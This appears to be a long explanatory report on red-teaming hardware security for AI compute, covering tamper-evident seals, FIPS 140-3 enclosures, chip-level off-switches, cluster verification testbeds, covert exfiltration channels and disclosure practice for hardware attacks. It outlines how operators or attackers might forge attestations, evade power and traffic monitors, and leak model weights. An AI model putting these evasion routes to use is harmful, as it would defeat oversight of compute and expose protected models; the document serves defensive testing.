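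Suppose the operator has altered 100 of 10,000 devices and the inspector checks 300. If he never misses an alteration, the chance that he finds at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If he misses half of them, it is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%.

| Altered devices out of 10,000 | Devices checked | Chance of finding one if the inspector misses none | If he misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 95% | 78% |
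| 100 | 600 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 10 | 300 | 26% | 14% |
| 1 | 300 | 3% | 1.5% |

An inspector who misses half the alterations can make up for it by checking twice as many devices, but only if the misses are independent. If there is instead a 50% chance that the operator has found an attack that the inspection procedure cannot reveal, the chance of detection is below 50% even if the inspector checks all 10,000 devices. Taking a few devices apart in a laboratory would then be better than looking at more of them from the outside.

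Random sampling suits an agreement between states or companies, because a cheater would probably have to alter many devices to gain much. It is a poor defence against theft, because altering one server can be enough to steal a model's weights. Under the deterrence condition *p* × *C* > *G*, a 78% chance of detection deters an operator who would lose 1.3 times what he hopes to gain. If the chance is 3%, the loss would have to be more than 33 times the gain.

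If the inspector wrongly suspects 2% of intact devices, he will raise about six false alarms in a sample of 300. If he also misses half of the altered devices, he will correctly identify only one or two. He therefore needs a second, more reliable test before he accuses anyone. Johnston and Garcia note that a stricter standard for calling a seal intact usually reduces missed attacks but increases false accusations.

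### What the FIPS 140-3 levels require

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, includes requirements for physical security. Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* and AMD's *Physical Security* summarise what each security level adds. Test laboratories work from an international list of the tests to run and the documents the maker must supply. NIST has modified this list for the US scheme.

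| Level | Main physical requirements | What the laboratory does, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Examines the module and its documents, without trying to break in |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering | Tries to open covers or remove seals, and looks for visible damage |
| 3 | Detection of tampering and a response to it; seals that can be told apart; protection or testing for abnormal conditions | Opens covers to see whether the module erases its secrets, checks whether a probe would fit through the vents, and tests the module at abnormal temperatures and voltages |
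| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults | Tries to cut or drill through the enclosure, checks that the secrets are gone, and tests the built-in protections |

Numbered seals become compulsory only at Level 3. Johnston and Warner consider a unique identifier a minimum requirement for any seal, because without one an intruder can replace the seal with another of the same kind. A Level 2 certificate therefore gives the customer renting the server little assurance that the seals are the original ones, unless the maker has numbered them anyway.

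*Tamper Resistance* describes a huge gap between Levels 3 and 4 under earlier versions of the standard, when experts could often break Level 3 devices easily. FIPS 140-3 has since made Level 3 stricter about abnormal temperatures and voltages, but it still requires the mesh over the whole enclosure only at Level 4. A buyer should check which version a certificate refers to. According to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, certificates under the previous version moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026.

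### Which enclosures have testers broken?

Early security modules had switches that cut power to the key memory when someone opened the lid. Attackers could cut through the casing instead, so makers added light and tilt sensors. A maintenance engineer was harder to stop because he could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Makers then set the electronics in hard epoxy resin, but a patient attacker could scrape it away and reach the chips.

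The most secure products also had a sensing barrier. In an early example from the mid-1980s, IBM wound fine wire through the epoxy so that cutting the wire would erase the keys. An attacker could slowly erode the epoxy to expose the wire without breaking it, then bypass it. In 2018, the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov used chemical etching to reach a battery-powered chip inside the Vasco Digipass 270, an authentication token, while the chip was still live. This shows that careful laboratory work can defeat wires in epoxy, but *Tamper Resistance* does not describe the token as certified.

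The IBM 4758, which held a Level 4 certificate, had four overlapping tracks in a plastic sheet. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material, which would have made the tracks hard to find. Academics attacked the device for five years without finding a way into its hardware. Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines, and said that nobody had publicly broken them. They mention that an older IBM device was broken, possibly referring to the software attacks on the 4758.

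Neither source describes a physical defeat of a Level 4 enclosure. This is encouraging, but few such devices exist and their makers publish little about how they work, so not many people can have tried. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably break the best enclosures available, though they can't estimate the cost per device. A red team could usefully measure it. The cost per device was 9 cents for the typical Los Alamos seal, but it might be very high for a mesh that takes weeks of laboratory work to defeat each time.

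As with the 4758, software can be the weak point even if the enclosure holds. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a programming error in a Gemalto security module by testing the software simulator in its development kit. They confirmed the error on a real module and used it to load their own firmware, which could read out every secret.

Testers also have to check that the keys are gone after an alarm. Memory chips keep traces of data for longer when cold, so the better devices include temperature alarms. Data that stay in one place for years can also leave a lasting imprint. In one old security module, about 90% of the relevant memory bits still matched the master keys at power-up. A module can avoid this by regularly changing how and where it stores its keys. A tester who uses only new modules would miss the problem.

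### What would an accelerator enclosure have to withstand?

Security modules are small and produce little heat, which makes them much easier to enclose than AI servers. The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees combines a processor that checks how an accelerator is used with an enclosure that protects both. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient if the aim is only to show what an accelerator has done. If the owner also promises not to use it in certain ways, the enclosure must disable the accelerator before an intruder can remove the checks.

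A modern accelerator can produce 1,200 watts of heat. The protective layer can run between the chip and its cooler, but it then has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metallised foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, with radio signals to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. A tester would concentrate on these crossings, since a mesh can't simply continue across a pipe.

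Small enclosures would need to be opened for repairs less often. Ideally, nobody would open an enclosure after the maker had closed it, but parts fail. Suppose each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year. The chance of at least one failure is then 5% in an enclosure with one accelerator, but 1 − 0.95⁷², or about 98%, in a rack of 72. After five years, about 16 of the 72 would have failed. The maker could include spares. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in a rack like NVIDIA's NVL72, where all accelerators connect through central switches, than in a grid like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Large enclosures are quicker to design, but an intruder who gets into one reaches every accelerator inside.

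False alarms are more serious if the enclosure's response is permanent. At the rate in the earlier example, one false alarm per chip every ten years, an owner of 10,000 accelerators would lose about 1,000 a year. If the owner could accept losing ten a year, a laboratory would have to run about 3,000 enclosures for a year without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. Few makers would do that before selling the product, so the first large customer would in effect be running the test.

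Vibration and electrical disturbances can set off alarms, but *Tamper Resistance* calls temperature the worst problem. Aircraft holds can reach −40°C, so a module that erases itself when frozen may not survive delivery. *Tamper Resistance* reports that security modules bought on eBay arrived dead. An accelerator enclosure would have to tolerate the cold during shipping and large temperature swings in operation.

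If the aim is to protect secrets, the enclosure can erase the keys and leave the accelerator usable. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that the owner can investigate any that stops. Johnston and Warner had proposed the same for cargo, because an intruder can block an alarm more easily than imitate a secret signal.

Petrie and Aarne describe design options but do not report that testers have attacked a finished accelerator enclosure. They expect owners to accept an added cost of perhaps 1% to 2% in typical cases, or 5% to satisfy regulations. Secure enclosures earned their good reputation from expensive modules, so a test should also establish whether an enclosure at that lower price is as strong.

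### Can anyone edit a modern chip?

An intruder who gets through the enclosure can probe or edit the chip itself. To probe it, they have to open the package without ruining the chip, find the wire that carries the secret, and read its signal while the chip runs, using a very fine needle or, in some cases, a laser. To edit it, they need a focused ion beam, which can cut or add wires so that, for example, a security check always passes. Both attacks require an expensive laboratory, people who can reverse-engineer the circuit, and spare chips to practise on.

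*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip that would make editing impractical. It would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block produces a fresh random number, and an outside authority signs this number to grant a limited amount of use. When this allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

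Small features will make editing a chip with an ion beam slower and less reliable, but they don't rule it out. Petrie argues that chips made with processes finer than 7 nanometres have features too small for the most common ion-beam tools. This is the weaker half of the argument, because names like "7 nanometre" no longer correspond to the size of any particular feature, and the wires in a chip's upper layers are much wider than those at the bottom. An attacker can look for a suitable wide wire or use a less common tool with a finer beam.

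The number of edits is a better defence. Suppose an attacker has to make 5,000 edits and any mistake ruins the chip. If each edit succeeds 99% of the time, he has practically no chance of finishing. If each succeeds 99.99% of the time, his chance is about 61%. At one hour per edit, a single chip would also take about seven months, and 10,000 chips, the scale that Petrie wants to prevent, would take 5,700 years of machine time. At one minute per edit, the total would be 95 years, which an organisation with 100 machines could finish in about a year. The main adversary Petrie considers has a budget of a billion dollars, so the claim depends heavily on how fast and reliable editing can become.

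The attacker may also need far fewer edits than Petrie suggests. Petrie writes in one place that the attacker would have to get past every block, and in another that the attacker would have to disable most of them. But chipmakers already sell accelerators with some faulty units switched off, so a partly working chip can be valuable. If 10,000 blocks were spread evenly over 100 computing units, about 100 edits might free one unit, plus the edits needed for the shared connections.

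The thousands of blocks are not fully independent defences, so an attacker would also look for weaknesses they share. A disturbance to a shared power supply might affect many blocks at once, and a design error could recur in every copy. Someone who stole the authority's signing key would not need to touch the chip. Petrie's countermeasures seem well chosen. They include several different block designs, checks at random times, and a signing key that works only if several parties cooperate.

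The design protects against unauthorised use, and its main version stores no secret that an attacker could extract. But an attestation key has to exist somewhere on the chip, and thousands of security blocks elsewhere would not stop an attacker from reading it.

Petrie analyses these attacks without testing them on hardware. A maker could test the central claim fairly cheaply on a small chip with a few dozen blocks, made with the same process as a real accelerator. A laboratory would try to disable the blocks one by one and record how long each edit took and how often it damaged the chip. It should also look for a single change that disables several blocks at once, because that shortcut could matter more than the time per edit.

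## How is an installed AI cluster tested as a whole?

A cluster can fail a test even if every component has passed its own, because the components depend on one another in ways nobody has tested. Different companies usually supply the chips, boards, network equipment and building, and each tests its own part. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report drawing on 21 experts, lists shared responsibility between vendors among the signs that a weakness needs urgent attention.

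### Why components that pass can fail together

Sometimes there is a gap between the components. Suppose a customer attaches network taps, which record the traffic on a cable, to 15 of a cluster's 16 outgoing cables. Even if all 15 taps work perfectly, the operator can send whatever he wants to hide through the last cable. A laboratory test of the taps would not reveal this gap.

Several checks may also depend on the same part. Suppose three independent checks each detect a hidden job half the time. The job then escapes all three in 12.5% of cases. But if all three depend on one circuit board, and there is a 30% chance that the attacker controls it, the job escapes in about 39% of cases (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125).

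Operations that are harmless on their own can also do damage in combination. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls these composition attacks. For example, one approved program might copy data from one part of an accelerator's memory to another, while a second sends finished answers to the user. If someone runs the first program on the weights and then the second on the copy, the weights leave the machine although both programs were validly signed. The accelerator could refuse to run programs outside an approved order, or engineers could merge them into larger programs and verify each as a unit. The paper lists the feasibility of both methods for real workloads as an open question.

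Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to find such problems. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, tests rented clusters in three phases: an audit, performance tests, and reliability tests with simulated hardware failures. These tests show how well a cluster handles accidental failures, but an attacker chooses which parts fail and when.

### A testbed in Europe

The company Lucid Computing plans to let a red team attack a complete system. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute that runs its own clusters. Lucid is adding monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100s, that remain in normal use. The equipment should let an outsider check claims about where the computing takes place, what it is for, and which model is loaded.

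In Lucid's design, the evidence comes from several places.

- A control board starts before the server's main processor. It checks the other components' firmware, provides the server's identity and signs its power readings.
- The TEEs in the processors and accelerators attest to the software and the model.
- A programmable network card and a device that limits traffic restrict what can leave. They produce records about the traffic without keeping its contents.
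- An "assurance node" inside the cluster compares all this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs, called a manifest. It then issues a receipt linked to the previous one, so that nobody can quietly remove a receipt from the series.

Lucid builds the system and repairs its flaws, but the institute decides how to attack it, without Lucid reviewing the plan in advance. Lucid promises to settle the publication rules before testing begins and to publish the results whether good or bad. This clearly improves on S.A.F.E., where a maker can withhold a bad report. The institute also operates the cluster, so its staff can realistically play a dishonest operator. They are independent of Lucid but are still its partners in the project.

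The table lists the planned targets. The right-hand column gives the likely purpose of each attack.

| Target | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|
| Debug ports and firmware chips | Altered firmware running under the server's real identity |
| Attestation | An unapproved model or unprotected machine that looks approved |
| Power readings | Computing that does not appear in the records |
| Network routing | A path out of the cluster that avoids the monitors |
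| Flooding | Monitors too overloaded to keep complete records |
| Side channels | Secrets from the hardware's physical emissions |
| Physical tampering | Access to the components without an alarm |

Lucid has set four conditions for accepting the system. The system's estimates of computation, based on power use, must be within 10% of H100 benchmarks. It must detect when the GPUs are moved without authorisation and when network traffic exceeds an approved limit. The company must also fix every vulnerability the testers find that is rated high or critical.

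These conditions are a reasonable start, but a system could meet them and still be easy to deceive. The 10% limit applies to benchmarks, and benchmark programs aren't designed to mislead the power meter. The location condition gives no minimum distance and no deadline for noticing a move. The repair condition depends on how good the red team is, because a team that finds no serious flaws leaves the company with nothing to fix.

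Lucid described the project at its start, while still asking for advice on which claims to attack first. No results appear to be public yet, so it isn't possible to say how well the design withstands attack.

There is little earlier testing to compare it with. Lucid reports that Amodo, which builds prototypes of verification systems, places attack testing among the least developed parts of the field. Amodo tracks methods that check a cluster by repeating part of its work. It finds significant progress on the algorithms, but grades four practical matters "not on track": the security of the servers that repeat the work, the reporting of results, assurance that installers have fitted the taps correctly, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of the repeated work has not started. Lucid cites these grades to support its own project, so it has an interest in the gap they describe.

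### How far away is the chip?

Lucid ties each server's location to its hardware identity, but the plan does not explain how to measure the location. One possible method uses signal delay. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures the time this takes. If *v* is the signal's speed and *t* the time for the round trip, the distance *d* must satisfy

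*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow for 750 kilometres.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and signing takes time. An operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer, since nobody can sign the random number before it arrives. A second landmark narrows the area. If two landmarks 800 kilometres apart each give a limit of 500 kilometres, the chip must be in the overlap of two circles, which is 200 kilometres wide and 600 kilometres long.

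Detecting a move is harder, because an operator who delays every answer from the first day can later move the server and remove some of the delay to keep the total response time the same. An inspector can prevent this by measuring the response time at installation, when the location is known, and rejecting answers that take longer than they should.

The larger weakness is that the calculation locates the signing key, which may not be in the chip. If the operator has copied the key to a computer near the landmark, the chip can be on another continent. A red team should also check whether someone could remove the accelerators but leave the control board in place. The accelerators' own attestations and the power readings might reveal this, which is a good reason to compare several kinds of evidence.

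### Comparing power, traffic and attestations

Suppose the manifest lists a ten-hour job that should use about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity and send out 2 gigabytes of answers. The readings below are invented.

| What the operator does | Signed power reading | Recorded traffic | Attested model | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the declared job | 51 kWh | 2 GB | Approved | Nothing to reveal |
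| Adds a hidden job | 70 kWh | 2 GB | Approved | The power reading |
| Adds a hidden job and falsifies the power reading | 51 kWh | 2 GB | Approved | A separate meter outside the server |
| Sends out extra data | 51 kWh | 40 GB | Approved | The traffic record |
| Runs another model of the same size and forges the attestation | 51 kWh | 2 GB | Approved | Repeating some of the requests |

The third and fifth rows have the same readings as the honest job, so comparing readings would reveal nothing. If the estimate can be wrong by 10%, a small hidden job, such as one that uses 4 kilowatt-hours, would look like an ordinary error. The operator could also declare more work than he does and use the spare power for something else.

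A meter outside the server would help because an attacker who controls the server can't simply change the meter's readings. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, argues that attestations from inside an adversary's data centre are probably insufficient against a well-resourced state, and that external measurements are more robust against some kinds of manipulation. Power readings are also coarse, so they reveal fewer commercial secrets, which can be an advantage between rivals.

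To catch the false model in the last row, a verifier can run some of the same requests on the approved model and compare the answers. But accelerators can add the same numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the result. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a red team should find out how much an operator can change within that tolerance.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that totals such as the amount of computing used for training are not enough. He considers the hardest violation to detect to be the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which could leave the power readings and the attested model unchanged. He proposes that taps compute fingerprints of all the traffic while the operator keeps the data. The verifier could later choose random samples, which the operator would have to submit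 for examination in an isolated facility. This would provide much more evidence than traffic records alone, but the operator would have to trust the facility with confidential data. Lucid also intends to build and test prototypes that repeat part of a cluster's work.

A covert adversary with a 90% chance of going unnoticed each day has only about a 4% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days, if the days are independent. However, Cankaya points out that the adversary could practise in secret on a copy of the system. The adversary would then use only attacks that work reliably, and the chance of going unnoticed would fall more slowly.

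False alarms make detection less useful. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000, every million will produce ten false alarms, and a cheater can claim that a real violation is another false alarm. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating each alarm and attributing it to error or malice. The European testbed could help, because its servers run real workloads and testers can count the alarms that occur when nobody is attacking.

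Evidence from the building could help explain an alarm. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining attestations with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls. If a tap stopped working, investigators could check who was in the room at the time. Aarne says much of the technology exists but lacks the precise standards an agreement would need.

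### Signals that bypass the network

Even if taps cover every network cable, hidden equipment can send data by radio, by sound or through the power supply. MIRI collected published results for several such channels.

| Channel | Published result | What sent the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100 kilobits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall | Ordinary computer memory |
| Sound in air | 180 kilobits per second over 6 metres | Purpose-built ultrasonic devices |
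| Sound in metal | 17 megabits per second through 6 centimetres of steel | Ultrasonic devices attached to a clean, flat surface |
| Power cable | 1 kilobit per second | Software that varied the processor's power use |

These experiments took place outside AI clusters, so they show what is physically possible but not what an attacker could achieve in a noisy, guarded server room.

The highest possible data rate *C* depends on the range of frequencies *B* and on the ratio of signal power *S* to noise power *N*:

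*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

To limit a radio channel with one gigahertz of bandwidth to one kilobit per second, a defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Shielding weakens the signal, while jamming adds noise that the attacker can't predict. Sensors monitor for unexpected transmissions, which forces the attacker to use less power, and inspectors look for hidden transmitters. MIRI also proposes filters and added noise for power cables.

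With these measures, MIRI expects a defender to limit covert signals to a few kilobits per second for less than 1% of the cluster's cost. At five kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take about three and a half years. But the cost estimate covers materials, not the guards and inspectors the design needs. Nobody has tested the complete set of defences. A red team could build one enclosure, hide transmitters in it and measure how much data gets out.

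### What the SL5 draft requires

When IAPS wrote its report, no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of one in March 2026. It aims to let AI companies reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

For the systems that process the most sensitive models, Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. MIRI cites tests in which existing enclosures reached this figure from 100 megahertz upwards, so the lower frequencies still need to be checked. The draft leaves open how strong the shielding must be.

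Accelerators must have their own root of trust, protected key storage and encrypted links to other accelerators. They must block the main processor's access to sensitive memory without that processor's help. Tamper protection must cover every place where data are unencrypted, including the computing circuits. Thiergart and colleagues say that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the main processor's TEE for memory isolation and code checks, and are unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

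The draft also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to copy, while the same connection could carry some 30,000 tokens of text a second at four bytes each. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit to be decided. The limit would offer little protection if a hidden device could send several megabits per second through the power cable, so testers need to examine the limiter and the shielding together.

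Under the draft, a company must test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the main processor can't read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. These are mainly conformance tests. The draft also includes tests of whether data can be smuggled out, but each company decides how often to run them. A company's own security chief or site manager can certify the building, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that gives.

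### What can two servers show about a large cluster?

Lucid acknowledges that 16 accelerators are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to scale the system to 100,000. The table shows how three small problems would grow at that scale. The error limit comes from the company, but the other two rates are invented.

| | 2 servers, 16 accelerators | 12,500 servers, 100,000 accelerators |
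|---|---|---|
| Computing equal to a 10% error | 1.6 accelerators | 10,000 accelerators |
| Faulty installations, at one server in 1,000 | 0.2% chance of any | About 12 |
| False alarms, at one per server per year | 2 a year | 34 a day |

Random errors in the power estimates would partly cancel out across thousands of servers, but an error common to every H100 would not. Faulty installations are a particular concern because an attacker needs to find only one. According to Lucid, the hardest parts of scaling up are the number of monitoring devices and ensuring that they are installed correctly.

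Covert signals add up too. MIRI's example puts an enclosure around each group of eight racks. If 100 such groups each leaked a different part of the same model at five kilobits per second, the whole 70-billion-weight model would leak in about 13 days, instead of the three and a half years it would take from one group. A second barrier around the building could prevent this, but a test on two servers would not show whether it worked.

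A large cluster also carries different traffic than a pair of servers. MIRI estimates that answering users' requests needs only a few gigabits per second in and out of a group of racks, which is cheap to monitor. Training across many groups of racks can need far more bandwidth, so monitors that keep up with two servers might miss data or slow training in a large cluster.

A successful attack on the small system would be more informative than a failed one. If the red team forges a receipt on two servers, the same flaw will probably affect any larger cluster with the same design. If the team fails, the larger cluster could still have weaknesses in its additional links, installations and staff. Monitoring any number of servers also cannot show what happens on unmonitored ones, so an operator could leave both test servers untouched and run the hidden job in another building.

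## How are findings reported without publishing a usable attack?

A tester who breaks a device has to give its maker enough detail to repeat the attack, which a thief could also use. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately first and publishing after an agreed delay. Software makers can normally ship a repair before the delay runs out. A fault in silicon can last as long as the chip, so hardware testers also have to decide which details to keep private after disclosing the fault.

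### From private report to paper

Suppose a university team, instead of the hired laboratory, had found the leak in the invented accelerator board and recovered its attestation key from power measurements. A contract would normally limit what the laboratory could publish. The university team has no contract, so how long it waits to publish depends on an understanding with the board's manufacturer.

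The team first reports the fault privately to the maker and proposes a publication date. Intel, for example, asks for the affected products and versions, a description of the fault and any known exploits, and provides a key for encrypting the report. The team doesn't need to send the stolen attestation key, because it can prove it has the key by signing a message the maker chooses.

The maker's engineers then try to reproduce the attack. Bittner and colleagues gave NVIDIA their experimental set-up and parameters for the Tegra X2, and NVIDIA rebuilt the experiment before confirming the result. A maker that skips this step has to rely on the team's judgment of how hard the attack is, and may overlook other products with the same fault.

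Next, the maker rates the severity, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10. For example, a complex attack might need no account on the machine, expose secrets and let the attacker forge data that other systems rely on. CVSS version 3.1 scores this attack 8.7 ("high") if it works over a network and 6.8 ("medium") if the attacker has to touch the device. This reduction makes sense for a laptop, but someone renting a server should ignore it because the server's operator already has physical access.

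The maker now decides whether to remove the fault, make the attack harder, wait to fix it in the next product, or say the attack falls outside the protection it promised. In the invented case, it releases the firmware fix and starts work on a new board.

Intel declared WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope, so it planned no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for either. Many companies check their machines automatically against that catalogue, so the people who run the servers may never learn of a fault without an entry.

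Researchers often tell large customers about a flaw before they tell the public. The GPUBreach team reported to NVIDIA, Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft on the same day, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. The TEE.fail team also told the operators of the services it had attacked, CyberInsider reports. The cloud companies and service operators could then change settings or move work to other machines while the hardware makers were still deciding what to do.

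Early notice is riskier when the operator is the suspected attacker, because the operator bought the boards and is the maker's direct customer. The person who needs protection rents from the operator. An early notice should therefore describe the defence and leave out how the attack works.

The public advisory and the paper come last, ideally together. If the paper comes first, customers learn about the attack before they have official advice. NVIDIA issued its notice on GPUThor four days before the paper, which gave customers little time to check their settings.

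### Six disclosures compared

The table puts GPUThor beside five earlier cases because it has the clearest staged release.

| Attack | Private report | Publication | Makers' response | What the researchers held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegra X2 | Date not public | 2021 | NVIDIA reproduced the attack, suggested protections for the board and said newer Tegra chips had countermeasures | No staged release announced |
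| Battering RAM | February 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Intel and AMD called it out of scope; Intel pointed to an integrity mode on some processors | Nothing needed to build the interposer |
| TEE.fail | Intel in April, NVIDIA in June, AMD in August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Intel and AMD called it out of scope; AMD planned no mitigation | No delay reported for the interposer's design, which the team released |
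| GPUHammer | Early 2025 | July 2025 | NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error correction | No further delay reported |
| GPUBreach | 11 November 2025 | April 2026 | Google paid a bounty; NVIDIA said it might update its advice | Full technical details, reportedly until 13 April |
| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | 25 August 2026 | NVIDIA updated its advice on 21 August | Attack code, until 15 November 2026 |

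The dates when TEE.fail was reported come from Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, and the February date for Battering RAM comes from SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes the private report of GPUHammer. Nussbacher (2025), in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, relays a news report that NVIDIA's public notice came out on 9 July. The date for GPUBreach's full details is less certain because it comes from a summary on the news site daily.dev. TechRadar gives the date of the GPUThor report.

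The Battering RAM and TEE.fail teams both followed coordinated disclosure and kept their findings secret before publication. The Battering RAM team then released everything needed to build its interposer, and the TEE.fail team released schematics, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports. AMD thanked the TEE.fail researchers for coordinating disclosure, but the same bulletin announced no mitigation.

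### Why are the delays so long?

Google's Project Zero, which mostly looks for software flaws, normally gives a maker 90 days to release a fix before it publishes the details. Intel had six to seven months' notice of TEE.fail, and Intel and AMD had seven to eight months' notice of Battering RAM. The GPUThor team waited 118 days before publishing.

A hardware maker needs more time because it may have to build a test bench before it can confirm the fault. If a firmware update can help, the maker has to test it on every affected product and pass it to server makers, which test it again on their own machines. Cloud companies then have to restart the servers without disrupting customers. If each of these four stages takes six weeks, the fix arrives after about five and a half months. A fix that requires new silicon takes much longer.

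Researchers usually present at conferences, whose schedules set many publication dates months in advance, so some of the delay has little to do with repairs. GPUThor's code, for example, is due in the same month as the conference where the team will present its paper. A gap of several months between report and publication therefore doesn't mean the maker needed that long to make repairs.

Waiting also carries a risk, because somebody else may find the same fault. If the chance of that were 3% a month, a figure invented for illustration, it would be about 19% over seven months and 52% over the two years that new silicon might take. Independent discovery does happen in this field. Two separate groups reported interposer attacks on Intel's SGX in 2025, and three teams published Rowhammer attacks on graphics-card page tables in the same month of 2026. Academic teams read the same papers and buy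 the same equipment, so they may be more likely than criminals to find the same fault. A well-funded intelligence service could be ahead of both.

### What if no fix is possible?

Delaying publication is useful only if somebody acts during the delay. AMD had two to three months' notice of TEE.fail and decided not to provide a mitigation. Another six months would probably have made no difference to its processors. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Arm also considers physical attacks out of scope, and that the Battering RAM researchers think a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. Keeping the attack secret until redesigned chips arrived would have left customers relying on a protection that the makers knew had failed.

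If there is no fix, the delay before publication should be as long as customers need to protect themselves by other means. They can stop accepting attestations from processors they don't recognise, withdraw certificates, move sensitive work to a better-guarded building or stop sharing vulnerable cards. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how well the machine behind it is physically protected. This is sound advice, but a renter can follow it only if the operator provides evidence of that protection.

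The maker also has to say plainly that the fault will remain. Otherwise customers may install an update like the invented firmware fix and assume it solved the problem.

According to The Next Web, the GPUThor researchers say no patch is possible without new hardware, yet they published the paper and are keeping the code private for another 82 days. Operators can use that time to switch on the available protections. A skilled team could probably rebuild the attack from the paper before then, so the delay mainly stops people who can run an attack program but couldn't write one.

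A notice can help administrators without including any attack code. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, sent its members a page on GPUThor that would teach an attacker almost nothing. It named the four cards on which researchers had caused errors and said that an attacker must be able to run programs on the card. It told administrators to list their cards, check two protective settings and begin with shared machines, which they could do in an afternoon. It also named two other models that members had used, because they have the same class of memory, but said that NVIDIA had not confirmed either as vulnerable.

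### Which details should each reader get?

A public report can normally include the affected versions, the class of attack, what the attacker needs and gains, and how to defend against the attack. Researchers usually hold back exact settings, recordings, working tools and extracted keys, at least at first.

| Detail | Maker | Customer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected versions, prerequisites, impact and defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
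| Class of attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time and equipment needed | Exact figures | Enough to judge the risk | In general terms |
| Settings, recordings and tools | Yes, encrypted | No | Later or never |
| Extracted keys | Proof of possession only | Which certificates to reject | Never |

Extracted keys are a separate case because they have no research value once the team has proved it had them, and anyone who obtained one could skip the attack.

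Here is how the university team's finding might read for each audience. The product and its version numbers are invented. The maker receives this:

> The security chip on revision 2 boards leaks the board's attestation key through its power use while signing. We recovered the keys from two ordinary boards running firmware 4.1. Finding the attack took seven weeks, and repeating it takes six hours. The encrypted attachment contains our recordings, settings and analysis software. We will sign a message of your choice to prove that we have both keys, and then destroy the keys. We propose to publish in six months.

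Customers hear from the maker when firmware 4.2 is ready:

> Anyone left alone with a revision 2 board can obtain its attestation key and use it to make an unprotected machine look protected. Firmware 4.2 raises the time needed from hours to about two days but does not stop the attack. Operators should reject attestations from older firmware and from boards not on their approved list. They should not use revision 2 boards to protect secrets from whoever has custody of the boards.

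The public advisory is shorter:

> The security chip on all revision 2 boards has a side-channel weakness. An attacker with physical possession of a board and specialised equipment could obtain its attestation key and impersonate the board. Firmware 4.2 slows the attack, but no update removes the weakness. Revision 3 will use a different security chip.

All three versions accurately describe the remaining risk. A vaguer advisory, such as "under certain conditions, information may be exposed", would hide that the operator himself can meet those conditions. It would do little to slow a competent attacker, who would try power measurements on a security chip anyway.

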